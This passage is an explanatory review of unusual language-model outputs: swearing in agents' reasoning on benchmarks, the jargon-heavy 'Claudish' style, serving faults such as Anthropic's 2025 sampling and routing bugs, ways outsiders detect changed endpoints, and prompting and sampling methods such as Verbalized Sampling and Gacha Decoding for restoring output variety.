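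The dates are weaker evidence of a recent change in training than they look. Newer models write far more reasoning, so they have more chances to swear, and about half the older models had produced too little text for the absence of swearing to mean much. Being new also isn't enough to make a model swear, since 44 of the 58 newer models never did. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) also mentions a December 2025 bug report in which Claude swore at a broken coding challenge, so the behavior had been reported before.

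Closely related models give a better comparison. The AI company Fireworks made Ember-1 by training Moonshot's Kimi K3 to match its original results with about 40% fewer reasoning tokens.

| Tasks | Related model: runs with swearing | Newer model: runs with swearing |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4 | MiMo V2.5 Pro: 0 of 198 | MiMo V2.6 Pro: 19 of 198 |
| Code Migration | MiMo V2.5 Pro: 0 of 140 | MiMo V2.6 Pro: 42 of 260 |
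| All benchmarks searched | Kimi K3: 19 of 3,771 | Ember-1: 31 of 1,676 |

The share of runs with swearing was nearly four times as high for Ember-1 as for K3, even though Fireworks had trained Ember-1 to write less. Longer reasoning therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the extra training probably changed how often the model swore. However, the two models may not have attempted the same mix of tasks.

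Frank told reporters that he didn't fully understand the cause. TechSpot reports his working theory that companies now train models on harder tasks, where they hit more dead ends, and that the language of frustrated people in the pretraining data resurfaces at those moments. This would also fit where the swearing appears. Models other than Inkling 2 Small wrote "fuck" in some of the runs Vals had graded, but never in a message. Preference training scores the answers people see, and people rarely want an assistant to swear at them. A reward for solving the task may not depend on the words the model uses while working. In that case, training stopped discouraging swearing rather than teaching it.

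### Is the swearing a useful signal?

Headlines presented the swearing as a sign of failure. TechSpot reported that 12% of runs with profanity succeeded, compared with 39% of all runs. The 12% seems to come from 33 graded runs in which a model other than Inkling 2 Small wrote "fuck", and 29 of those failed. Charter 97's *ИИ начал ругаться матом при решении сложных задач* (2026) counts 635 cases of swearing in total, so the 12% figure leaves out nearly all of them.

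Of Inkling 2 Small's 48 graded runs with "fuck", 46 failed, compared with about 75% of all its graded runs. Vals concluded that swearing doesn't predict failure, which is only partly right. Seeing the word raises the estimated chance of failure from 75% to 96%, but 96% of the failed runs contained no swearing, so an alarm based on it would miss almost every failure. The word may also add nothing to what the length of the run already indicates. To find out, Vals would have to compare runs of the same length on the same task.

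The signal also differs between models. MiMo V2.6 Pro swore in 133 of its 198 runs on ProgramBench, which asks an agent to rebuild a program from its behaviour. Swearing that common can't help much in identifying the bad runs. MiMo also tended to write "fuck" early in a run, while Inkling 2 Small did so late. Some of the swearing comes when a model reports progress, whether or not it has made any. In one run, Inkling 2 Small swore as it announced that it finally understood the task.

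The text around a swear word is often more useful than the word itself. When Inkling 2 Small's cleanup command had been killing its own jobs, the model's outburst contained a correct diagnosis that an engineer could act on. Penalising profanity in the reasoning would make the logs more polite without solving more tasks, and it might remove a clue to where a run went wrong. The asteroid run, by contrast, had a serious fault because the model repeated sentences in a loop, and the fault would have been just as serious whatever those sentences said.

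In *Sweary AI*, Wilton (2026) notes that the swearing closely resembles what people do when a task goes badly, but leaves open whether it reflects some kind of consciousness or only the likely words for the context. The counts can't show which is true, or whether swearing helps a model as it seems to help people. TechSpot sees no sign of a benefit, but detecting one would take an experiment that suppressed the swearing in some runs and left it in others.

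### Claudish

Users do see the other disputed habit, "Claudish", a nickname for the English of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and of similar tools. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng describes it as very short statements that use compact technical vocabulary to express complicated relationships. Common expressions include "load-bearing" and "gated on". For example, an agent might report that "the retry is gated on the lock, which is load-bearing". This means that the program tries again only if it holds the lock, and that other parts of the program depend on that lock.

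This language is meaningful and can be precise, unlike a glitch token's output. The words come from real technical fields. Deng finds Claude distinctive in how often it uses them and how it combines them, drawing on more specialist vocabularies than any one person is likely to know. This makes the result hard to read for anyone who hasn't spent much time with coding agents. Deng built a translator for it that has drawn more than a million views on X.

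Some users regard the style as a decline in quality. The AI Downside's *‘It Answers in Poetry Now’* (2026) collected a week of August complaints from Reddit about Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. People described simple answers buried under jargon and "poetry", and some had gone back to older models. Others replied that the models might be more capable even if their prose was worse. The site exists to document AI's downsides and the users chose to complain, so the collection can't show how common the problem is. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #176 Part 1*, also found Claude's writing increasingly hard to read, but wondered whether the people who mind are unusual.

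The complaints about wordiness and Deng's description of the style as concise can both be right, because an answer can be too long while each of its sentences is too dense. Asking for shorter answers might then make them worse by removing what little explanation is left.

Nobody has traced Claudish to a reward the way OpenAI traced the goblins. Pressure to use fewer tokens or fine-tuning on earlier agents' reports could encourage it. The same kind of audit would work here, using pairs of answers to one coding task, with and without "load-bearing", to check which gets the higher reward. If answers with the phrase got higher rewards even when readers understood them less well, that would be good evidence of a training failure. If programmers worked faster with the compressed version, the reward would be working as intended for them.

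The same sentence can therefore be good output for one reader and bad output for another. An engineer who reads agents' reports all day may want "gated on" because it saves time and has an exact meaning. A shop owner who asked why the website went down can't use an answer written that way, so for that reader the style lowers quality, even if the answer is accurate. When a reader understands two phrasings equally well, the choice between them is a matter of taste. Deng says that learning the style spares people from repeatedly asking for simpler language, which suggests that agents can write more plainly. If training got anything wrong, then, it was the agents' sense of when to do so.

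Human usage, the standard for comparison, is also changing. Deng has started saying "byte-identical" in conversation and hears colleagues in the technology industry doing the same. If enough people write that way, such phrases will appear in the human text that future models learn from, and a count like OpenAI's will no longer show anything unusual.

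## The case that strange outputs come from outside the trained model

A well-trained model can still produce nonsense, because other software assembles its context, sends each request to a server, runs the computation on specialised chips and samples the tokens. A mistake in any of these steps is a serving fault, and retraining the model wouldn't fix it. The outputs can look just like those of a badly trained model, so the companies involved had to look beyond the outputs to find the cause.

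### ChatGPT's gibberish in February 2024

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began answering ordinary questions with nonsense. Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024) quotes a reply that included the words "Would it glad your clickies to grasp-turn-tooth". Some Reddit users suspected a change in the temperature setting, according to ITPro's *ChatGPT has gone haywire, and nobody knows why*. Their guess was reasonable, but they couldn't check it because ChatGPT's website doesn't show the setting.

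OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes the strange outputs to an optimisation the company had just deployed. Its inference kernels, the small programs that do the model's arithmetic on graphics chips (GPUs), returned wrong results in certain GPU configurations. A text model picks numbers that stand for tokens, and the faulty kernels led it to pick slightly wrong ones. The errors probably compounded as each answer went on.

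OpenAI announced that it had identified the problem seven minutes after it announced the investigation, and declared ChatGPT normal about seven and a half hours later. That is too little time to retrain a large model, although a company could switch back to older weights that quickly. OpenAI's statement that the problem depended on GPU configuration is better evidence that the cause was outside the trained model, because the weights are the same on every GPU. But its short explanation includes no comparison between configurations, so outsiders can't check this.

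### Anthropic's three faults of 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which covers August and September 2025, gives much more detail. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers can reach the models through Anthropic's own service, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

The first fault began on 5 August, when some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for an upcoming context window of a million tokens. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing sent many more to those servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The postmortem doesn't explain why those servers gave worse answers to ordinary requests.

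Some users were affected much more than others. Routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, and one person could get a whole session of bad answers while a colleague got none. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. Sonnet 4's weights were presumably the same everywhere, so they can't explain such large differences.

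The second fault, which produced the strangest text, began on 25 August, when Anthropic put a wrong configuration on its TPU servers. An optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions, and code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change. It didn't affect customers on Bedrock or Vertex AI. A model can also learn during training to switch languages (MoDA's reward included a penalty for this), so a stray Thai word alone isn't enough to tell whether training or a server fault caused it.

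### How the most probable token disappeared

The third fault was in the code that chooses tokens. Claude normally uses top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.99 or 0.999, so the program has to rank candidate tokens by probability. The model is spread over tens of chips, which complicates the ranking.

In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU code occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, and added a workaround. The cause was a mismatch in precision. The model computed probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the TPU's processor works natively with 32 bits. The compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, therefore converted some operations to 32 bits to make them run faster. As a result, operations that should have selected the same top token could select different ones.

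In a simplified case, the top token has a probability of 0.501, which the 16-bit format rounds to 0.5. One operation computes the maximum as 0.501, and another keeps only the tokens whose probability reaches that maximum. The top token is dropped because its probability is stored as 0.5.

Engineers later traced this mismatch and rewrote the sampling code. They also removed the December workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause. The new code went live on 25 or 26 August 2025 (Anthropic gives both dates).

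The workaround had been hiding another bug. The TPU code used an approximate top-k, which finds the most probable tokens quickly but may make mistakes among the least probable ones, where they hardly matter. But for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together), the operation returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token.

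In the earlier soup example, dropping "hot" would leave "cold" with 88% of the probability and "loud" with 12%, about as much as "loud" got when the temperature doubled. The harm is greater when only one token is right. If a line of code needs a closing bracket and the model gives that bracket 99.9% of the probability, dropping it almost guarantees an error.

The bug was hard to pin down because the same prompt could work one time and fail the next, depending on which operations ran before or after and whether debugging tools were enabled. Anthropic's engineers isolated the top-k error in a short piece of code that gave correct results on CPUs. This is strong evidence that the fault was in how the compiler handled the operation on TPUs, not in anything Claude had learned.

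It is unclear how many models the bug affected. Anthropic confirmed it in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It also reversed the change in Opus 3 on 12 September because users' complaints were consistent with the bug. It never reproduced the error in Sonnet 4 but removed the code there anyway. It also switched to an exact top-k, which is slightly less efficient.

At first, Anthropic couldn't distinguish the complaints from the normal variation in user feedback. The problem didn't show up in its benchmarks, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Rare faults also have little effect on an average score. One that affects 0.8% of requests lowers the score by less than one percentage point, even if every affected request fails. The three faults overlapped and had different symptoms on different platforms, so they looked like a random decline.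 When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's change in load balancing.

### Claude Code in March 2026

A model can also seem worse when its weights and servers are working properly. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced a month of complaints to changes in its products, including the Claude Code application, which builds the requests that go to the model.

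On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen, and in internal tests medium effort gave slightly worse results with much less waiting. Users found the model less intelligent, but most kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April. The change was more like a poor choice of sampling settings than a serving fault in the strict sense, since the software did what its designers intended and users could undo the change themselves.

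The change of 26 March contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the context, so the model has a record of why it edited a file or ran a command. To make old sessions cheaper to resume, Anthropic meant to delete the older reasoning once, after a session had been idle for more than an hour. Instead, the program deleted it on every later turn and kept only the latest block. The model had less and less record of its reasons, so it became forgetful and repetitive and made odd choices of tools. In the earlier notation, P(y | x; θ), the bug changed the context x but not the weights θ.

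Anthropic began investigating in early March, but again found the reports hard to tell from ordinary variation, and at first neither its staff's own use nor its tests reproduced the problems. An unrelated change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the deletion bug in most command-line sessions, so testers missed it even in the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April. An April instruction limiting the length of answers did further harm. The best evidence that the weights were sound is that the API, through which developers send requests directly to the same models, was unaffected throughout.

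### Telling a serving fault from a training failure

A training failure should appear wherever the same weights run with the same context and settings, while a serving fault may disappear when the software or hardware changes.

Timing is the easiest sign to check. Most of these faults began on the day of a deployment and ended when engineers reversed it, whereas the goblin habit grew over successive models. But releasing a new model can also change outputs suddenly, so a sudden start points to a serving fault only if the weights didn't change. A fault that is small at first can also appear to start later than it did. Misrouting began on 5 August, but complaints didn't spike until more than three weeks later.

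A more direct test is a reference run, in which an engineer runs the same weights and context through trusted software and compares each token's probability with the server's. Suppose the server gives a Thai word a high probability in the middle of an English answer. If the reference run gives the word almost no probability, the server is at fault. If the word is likely in both, either the model learned to produce it or something in the context makes it likely.

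The two runs will rarely match exactly, even when nothing is wrong. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. The company Thinking Machines attributes the differences mainly to varying server load, which changes the batch size (quoted in a blog post by Willison, 2025). *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a Qwen3 model was given the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, even though the sampler always took the top token.

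Comparing probabilities could also miss a fault like Anthropic's third, where the model may compute the right probabilities before the sampling code loses the best token. Karvonen and colleagues check the chosen tokens as well. Many sampling programs add a random number gᵢ, multiplied by the temperature, to each token's score and choose the highest total:

chosen token = the i with the largest uᵢ + T · gᵢ

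A checker who knows the seed that generated the random numbers can work out which token the server should have chosen. In the soup example at T = 1, the scores are 3, 2 and 0. Adding random numbers of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2 gives totals of 3.1, 2.4 and 0.2, so the server should write "hot". If it writes "loud", the gap between the two totals is 2.9, far more than rounding would normally cause.

On servers that worked correctly, more than 98% of tokens matched. The team also simulated a bug that ignored the model's scores for 1% of tokens and instead picked at random from the top 2 or the top 32. The method detected both versions in Llama 3.1 8B. With a Qwen3 model on mixed hardware, the average gap was too small to reveal the top-2 version, so the team needed a measure that gave more weight to rare, large gaps.

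| Test | Result expected from a serving fault | Result expected from a training failure | Can an outside user run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the start date with deployments and model releases | Starts with a software change while the weights stay the same | Starts with new weights and lasts until the company replaces them | Partly, because companies don't announce every change |
| Send the same requests through other platforms or hardware | Failure rate differs or the fault is absent | Failure rate is similar | Partly: users can choose the platform but seldom the chip |
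| Send the same context through the API instead of the app | Fault disappears if the app caused it | Fault remains | Yes, if the API offers the same model and the user can reproduce the context |
| Run the same weights on trusted software | Fault disappears | Fault remains | Only for models with public weights |
| Compare token probabilities and choices with a reference run | Differences exceed numerical noise | Both runs agree, and both favour the odd output | Only for models with public weights; probabilities also require an API that returns them |
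| Repeat a fixed prompt over time | Outputs shift without a change of weights | Outputs stay stable until the weights change | Yes, but the test can't identify the cause of a shift |

If a fault has been present on every platform since a model's release, checking when the strange outputs began or comparing platforms would not reveal it. Only the tests that use trusted software would, and for a closed model only the company can run those.

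### What outsiders have found

Outside checks are much more informative when a model's weights are public. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared outputs from Meta's published Llama weights with outputs from 31 commercial endpoints, which are addresses where companies serve a model. Eleven endpoints differed. These weren't necessarily broken, because a provider may deliberately compress the weights to save money or add a watermark.

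For closed models, outsiders can mostly detect only change. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour over more than four months and recorded the log-probabilities of the first token of the reply. They averaged each token's log-probability over 24 requests and compared neighbouring periods:

S = (1/n) · Σ | averageᵢ(before) − averageᵢ(after) |

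Here n is the number of different tokens that appeared. A large, unusual jump in S counted as a suspected change, and the team found 37. The method costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, but it needs log-probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints they reached on OpenRouter returned. It also can't distinguish new hardware from a new model. When the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

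*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) sets up a similar test for users without special access. The test is formally defined as detecting a change in the model's weights, θ, but the paper also counts a new system prompt as a change to detect. A positive result therefore wouldn't show that the weights had changed.

A negative result can mean even less. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), none of three methods reliably detected Gemma and Mistral models whose weights had only 8-bit precision, although the paper's own method was good at detecting hidden system prompts. Intermittent faults are even harder to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that when a substitute model wrote a fifth of the outputs, the test from Gao and colleagues flagged the substitution about 5% of the time, no more often than it would by chance. Anthropic's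 misrouting affected an even smaller share, at most 16% of requests in any hour. Gibberish would be easier to detect than output from a similar model, but a slight drop in quality might not be.

Outside users often have only a company's notice as evidence of what went wrong. In August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra intermittently returned malformed or unexpected content for about ten and a half hours, according to IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026). The short duration suggests a serving fault, but the notice gave no cause. The first notice in OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), from 27 October, also gave no cause.

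Some ChatGPT users had better evidence later in August. In the forum thread *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, one user posted server metadata from 23 August showing that a request for GPT-5.6 with extended thinking had gone to GPT-5.5-mini. Bad answers to such requests aren't evidence about GPT-5.6's training, because GPT-5.6 didn't write them. Some of these cases may not have been faults. In another thread, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* (2026), someone apparently from OpenAI's staff explained that the company may temporarily limit access to some models because of activity on an account.

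## Whether prompts and sampling settings can restore variety

If a model recommends the same car to everyone, post-training may have removed its ability to recommend other cars, or may only have made it unlikely to do so when asked for a single recommendation. In the second case, a different prompt or sampling setting could restore variety without retraining. Researchers have tried both, and changing the prompt has worked much better.

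### Typicality bias

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposed the best-known prompt of this kind, which asks for several answers along with their probabilities, as in "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". The paper's explanation of why this should work starts with the people whose ratings are used in preference training.

Because of typicality bias, the preference for familiar-sounding text, a rater may choose the more conventional of two equally good answers. Zhang and colleagues measure how typical an answer is by its log-probability under a base model, and write the reward as

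r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is how good the answer really is, α is the strength of the bias, and ε is noise that is the same for every answer to a prompt. Putting this reward into the earlier formula for the best possible model under preference training gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp( r_true(x, y) / β ), where γ = 1 + α/β

The last factor is the same for equally good answers, so training raises their probabilities to the power γ and rescales them. Suppose the base model gives three equally good jokes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α is twice β, so that γ is 3. The cubes are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which rescale to about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The most typical joke used to appear half the time and now appears more than three-quarters of the time.

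To check that the bias exists, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public collection of rated answers. Both answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters still tended to find the more probable answer more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. Some of this may be a preference for quality, since equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear sentences are often more probable than clumsy ones.

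The estimate also doesn't show how large γ is in practice, because it is based on log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, the equivalent α is 200 times smaller, or about 0.003. If the reward had the same scale as the ratings and β were 0.1, γ would be about 1.03, a much milder sharpening than in the joke example.

Bias in the ratings also can't directly explain variety that disappears before preference training starts. When Zhang and colleagues had the checkpoints of Tülu 3 70B continue poems, the mean embedding distance was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after direct preference optimization. About 71% of the drop therefore came before preference training. Olmo 3 also lost the most variety during supervised fine-tuning.

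### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized Sampling could work even if typicality bias is a minor cause of the problem. If a model always gives the most typical response, a request for one joke will produce the same joke each time, but the most typical response to a request for five jokes is a list of different jokes. Zhang and colleagues argue that asking for probabilities works better than asking for a list, because the most typical response is then a distribution like the one the model learned in pretraining. They asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a distribution over the US states, and its average over ten trials came close to how often each state appears in a large pretraining corpus. When asked directly for a state, the model mostly named the same few, such as California and Texas.

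The main experiments on Verbalized Sampling used poems, stories and jokes, with 100 prompts for each and 30 outputs per prompt. The mean embedding distance was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high with Verbalized Sampling as with ordinary prompting. One prompt asked for a story beginning "Without a goodbye". In all three samples the paper prints from ordinary prompting, a woman called Elara has vanished and her side of the bed is cold. The three samples from Verbalized Sampling are about a friend's email, the last star going out, and a DJ who collapses behind his turntables.

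Human raters noticed the difference too. They compared pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

A plain list gave nearly all of the gain for jokes but almost none for stories, so the request for probabilities seems to have mattered for stories.

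The simplest version of Verbalized Sampling lowered quality somewhat, especially in smaller models. More elaborate versions, which added step-by-step reasoning or asked for further batches in the same conversation, improved quality in larger models. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones. After direct preference optimization, Tülu 3 retained about 67% of the base model's variety with Verbalized Sampling, compared with 24% with ordinary prompting.

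A test with synthetic training data suggests that much of the extra variety was useful. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 mathematics problems with each kind of prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned three small models on the results. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 30.6% after training on problems requested one at a time, 34.3% with plain lists and 36.1% with Verbalized Sampling. The small models averaged 32.8% without this training, so the repetitive problems requested one at a time lowered their accuracy.

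### Independent tests

*Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative outside comparison. It counts only outputs whose quality exceeded 95% of the average for ordinary sampling on the same prompt, then computes their Vendi score, the effective number of different outputs. The closed models (Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5) produced 256 outputs per prompt, and the open models 512.

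| Model | Chat: ordinary | Chat: plain list | Chat: verbalized | Stories: ordinary | Stories: plain list | Stories: verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.84 | 7.87 | 4.10 | 5.53 | 5.65 | 6.91 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.94 | 7.19 | 5.11 | 5.27 | 6.63 | 8.18 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2.62 | 10.27 | 7.49 | 6.26 | 3.90 | 6.43 |
| Inkling Large | 2.75 | 13.69 | 4.15 | 6.39 | 3.71 | 6.71 |

Verbalized Sampling beat ordinary sampling in every comparison, so the original result also holds on newer models. But asking for a plain list worked better than Verbalized Sampling on chat for all four models, and on prompts for image generation. Geng and colleagues suggest that their lists did better than those in earlier work because the team tuned the list length and drew many more outputs.

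The order reverses for stories, where long lists lead to poor writing. With GPT-OSS, only 25% of the stories produced by Verbalized Sampling passed the quality test, compared with 75% of ordinary ones, and the gain in useful variety was tiny.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found Verbalized Sampling similar to or worse than asking for all the answers. On simple questions with many answers, up to 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities with a plain request and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. Asking for probabilities doesn't seem to have lowered the score, since a plain request in the system prompt covered only 76.3%.

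Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having several answers in one context, where the model can avoid repeating itself. NoveltyBench also suggests this, since leading models were roughly as varied as a group of people when the models' earlier answers stayed in the conversation.

### Letting a program roll the dice

A list's variety still depends on what the model puts in it. Geng and colleagues' method, Gacha Decoding, takes most of the random choices away from the model. For a story about a dog, the model first names a few decisions to make, such as the setting and the narrator. It then lists at least 32 settings, and a random number generator picks one. If the generator picks ancient Rome, the model lists narrators who would fit ancient Rome, and so on. After four decisions and a random choice among eight overall plans, the model writes the story.

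With Claude Opus 4.8, this method raised the effective number of good chat answers from 1.84 to 13.12, and of good stories from 5.53 to 11.84. Asked for a horror story set in a Singapore apartment building, Opus wrote several in the second person ("You move into Block 114"), which no other method produced in 256 attempts. The share of valid chat answers fell from 95% to 80%, while story quality rose slightly. However, the story prompts named the eight features on which the researchers then measured variety. The rival prompting methods included the same features, but ordinary sampling apparently didn't, so the comparison with ordinary sampling may exaggerate the gain.

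The random choices have to come from outside the model. When Opus chose from its own lists, its chat score fell from 10.61 to 5.34 in a test with 128 outputs, because it favoured options near the middle. The method hardly needs randomness in the model's own sampling, though. When GPT-OSS always took its most probable token, its chat score fell only from 10.08 to 9.62. The weights could therefore already produce the varied answers, given a context that led to them.

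### What a higher temperature does

Raising the temperature instead gives poor results. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) collected 990 ideas from GPT-4o at each temperature. The ideas covered 22 categories at 1.0 and 23 at 1.5. At 2.0, the text was so often garbled that the ideas couldn't be categorised reliably.

The formula for typicality bias shows part of the reason. A temperature of T raises probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales them, so in the joke example a temperature of 3 would turn 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05 back into 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. But the temperature applies to the whole formula, including the part that rewards quality:

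π*^(1/γ) ∝ π_ref · exp( r_true / (γβ) )

The setting can't remove the typicality bias without weakening the term that favours better answers. With γ = 3, removing the bias shrinks that term to a third of its size.

This treats each joke as a single choice, while real sampling settings work token by token. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, studied that process in 14 language models. If V is the set of all valid outputs for a request, they define

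- *Validity:* Val = Σ p(y), summed over the outputs y in V. This is the probability that an output is valid.
- *Diversity:* Div = exp(H) / |V|, where H is the entropy of the model's distribution over valid outputs alone. This is the effective number of valid outputs as a share of all of them.

If the three jokes were the only valid outputs, sharpening their probabilities would lower Div from 0.93 to 0.63 while Val stayed at 1.

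Banayeeanzade and colleagues describe two properties of an ideal next-token distribution. A distribution has *order calibration* if every valid token is at least as probable as every invalid one. It has *shape calibration* if each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid outputs it can begin. For a random US state, "New" should get 8%, because it begins four of the fifty names, and "Texas" should get 2%.

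Real distributions tend to have a few very probable tokens followed by the unreliable tail described earlier. Suppose one valid token has a probability of 90%, nine other valid tokens have 1% each, and 10,000 invalid tokens share the last 1%.

| Temperature | Favourite valid token | Nine other valid tokens together | 10,000 invalid tokens together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 18% | 43% |
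| 2 | 8% | 8% | 84% |

Even at a temperature of 2, each rare valid token is 100 times as probable as any one invalid token. But there are so many invalid tokens that, as the temperature rises, they together have most of the probability before the nine rare valid tokens become common. Order calibration is perfect in this example, and the problem is entirely in the shape of the probability distribution.

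Longer outputs lose more variety. Banayeeanzade and colleagues proved a bound for a simplified model in which every valid token ranks above every invalid one and probabilities fall by a constant factor from each rank to the next. As the required validity approaches 100%, the best possible Div falls towards a limit of at most 1/2ᵐ, where m is the number of steps with more than one valid token. With ten such steps, the limit is at most about 0.1%.

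### When valid and invalid tokens are mixed together

A cutoff rule would fix the invented example. Top-k with k = 10 removes every invalid token, and at a temperature of 2 the nine rare tokens then share 49% of the probability. Similarly, when Llama 3.1 8B Instruct named a random US state, a rule given the number of valid tokens at each step, but not which ones they were, achieved perfect validity and diversity. Ordinary top-k, top-p and min-p did worse because they set their cutoffs without that information.

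In open-ended text, valid and invalid tokens are mixed together in the model's ranking, so even a perfectly chosen cutoff can't separate them. Banayeeanzade and colleagues had Qwen3.5-35B write a very short story beginning with "In" and forced it to continue with tokens of widely different ranks. The token at rank 201 led to a good story about "Obsidian City". Rank 208 produced the misspelling "Ineeded". Rank 507 gave "Inebriated" and another good story, rank 508 put Chinese characters into an English sentence, and rank 10,002 led to a good story about an eco-station. Any cutoff low enough to include the eco-station story also lets in many invalid tokens.

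The team repeated this over up to three consecutive tokens, and a language model judged the completed texts. Even the best cutoff, chosen separately at each point, excluded valid continuations to keep out invalid ones, and the trade-off got worse with each step. Larger models did only slightly better. These results may exaggerate how mixed valid and invalid continuations are in the ranking, since the judge agreed with human labels only 81% of the time, and wrong labels would make even a perfect ranking look mixed.

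In a further test, for the first two steps of each text, the researchers sampled only from tokens the judge had approved, then let generation continue normally. Mean embedding distance was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best top-k setting and 0.25 without a cutoff. This suggests that cutoffs exclude tokens that lead to different texts, but the reported spread of about 0.15 around each figure makes the advantage over top-k uncertain.

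Small losses at each step multiply. If a cutoff rule keeps 80% of the valid continuations at each of 20 steps, only 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, of the valid outputs remain reachable. The *compounding theorem* turns this into a limit on every possible cutoff rule. It calls a step *hard* if keeping the loss of precision at or below η forces a loss of recall of at least ρ. Precision is the share of kept tokens that are valid, recall is the share of valid continuations that remain reachable, and each loss is the negative logarithm of that share. If there are m hard steps and at least 1 − δ of the outputs must be valid, then

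reachable share of valid outputs ≤ exp( −ρ · [ m − ln(1/(1 − δ)) / η ] )

whenever the bracket is positive. The subtraction is there because a rule can afford to be careless at a few steps. If 90% of outputs must be valid and η is 0.05, it can afford this at only about two steps. With ρ = 0.223, which corresponds to keeping 80%, 22 hard steps then leave about 1%.

The theorem doesn't show that ordinary text contains many hard steps, and the experiments covered only three steps at a time. Even a small share of the valid outputs can include a lot of variety. With four valid words at each of 20 steps, there are about a trillion valid texts, and 1% of them is about ten billion. Counting the reachable texts doesn't show whether they include every plot a reader would care about, in fewer wordings, or are all about Elara.

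### Whether the results conflict

The theorem is compatible with the results of Verbalized Sampling and Gacha Decoding. It limits what a cutoff rule can do with the probabilities produced by a fixed prompt, while these two methods change the prompt and therefore the probabilities. For example, once a model has written a joke about a tired barista, that joke is much less likely to be the next item in its list.

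*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, a study of Olmo 3, claims that the collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", which is harder to reconcile with the success of prompts. But that claim is based on one intervention, suppressing the Think models' reasoning at fixed sampling settings. The researchers didn't ask for lists or probabilities, or supply random choices from outside, so their result doesn't rule out other prompts restoring variety.

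Other changes to the format do seem to affect variety. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), models that reasoned in a mix of languages at temperature 1 gave answers about as varied as those from English reasoning at temperature 2. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that chat templates narrow output even at high temperatures.

The Olmo 3 claim is therefore too strong if it covers everything one can do at inference. However, the narrow response to a plain request does come from the weights, and prompts may not recover all the lost variety. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) put some layers of the pretrained model back into post-trained models from three families. When every version was prompted with Verbalized Sampling, the models with restored layers gave the most varied answers and remained highly accurate, so changing the weights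 recovered some variety that this prompt alone had not.

### Lost answers and unused answers

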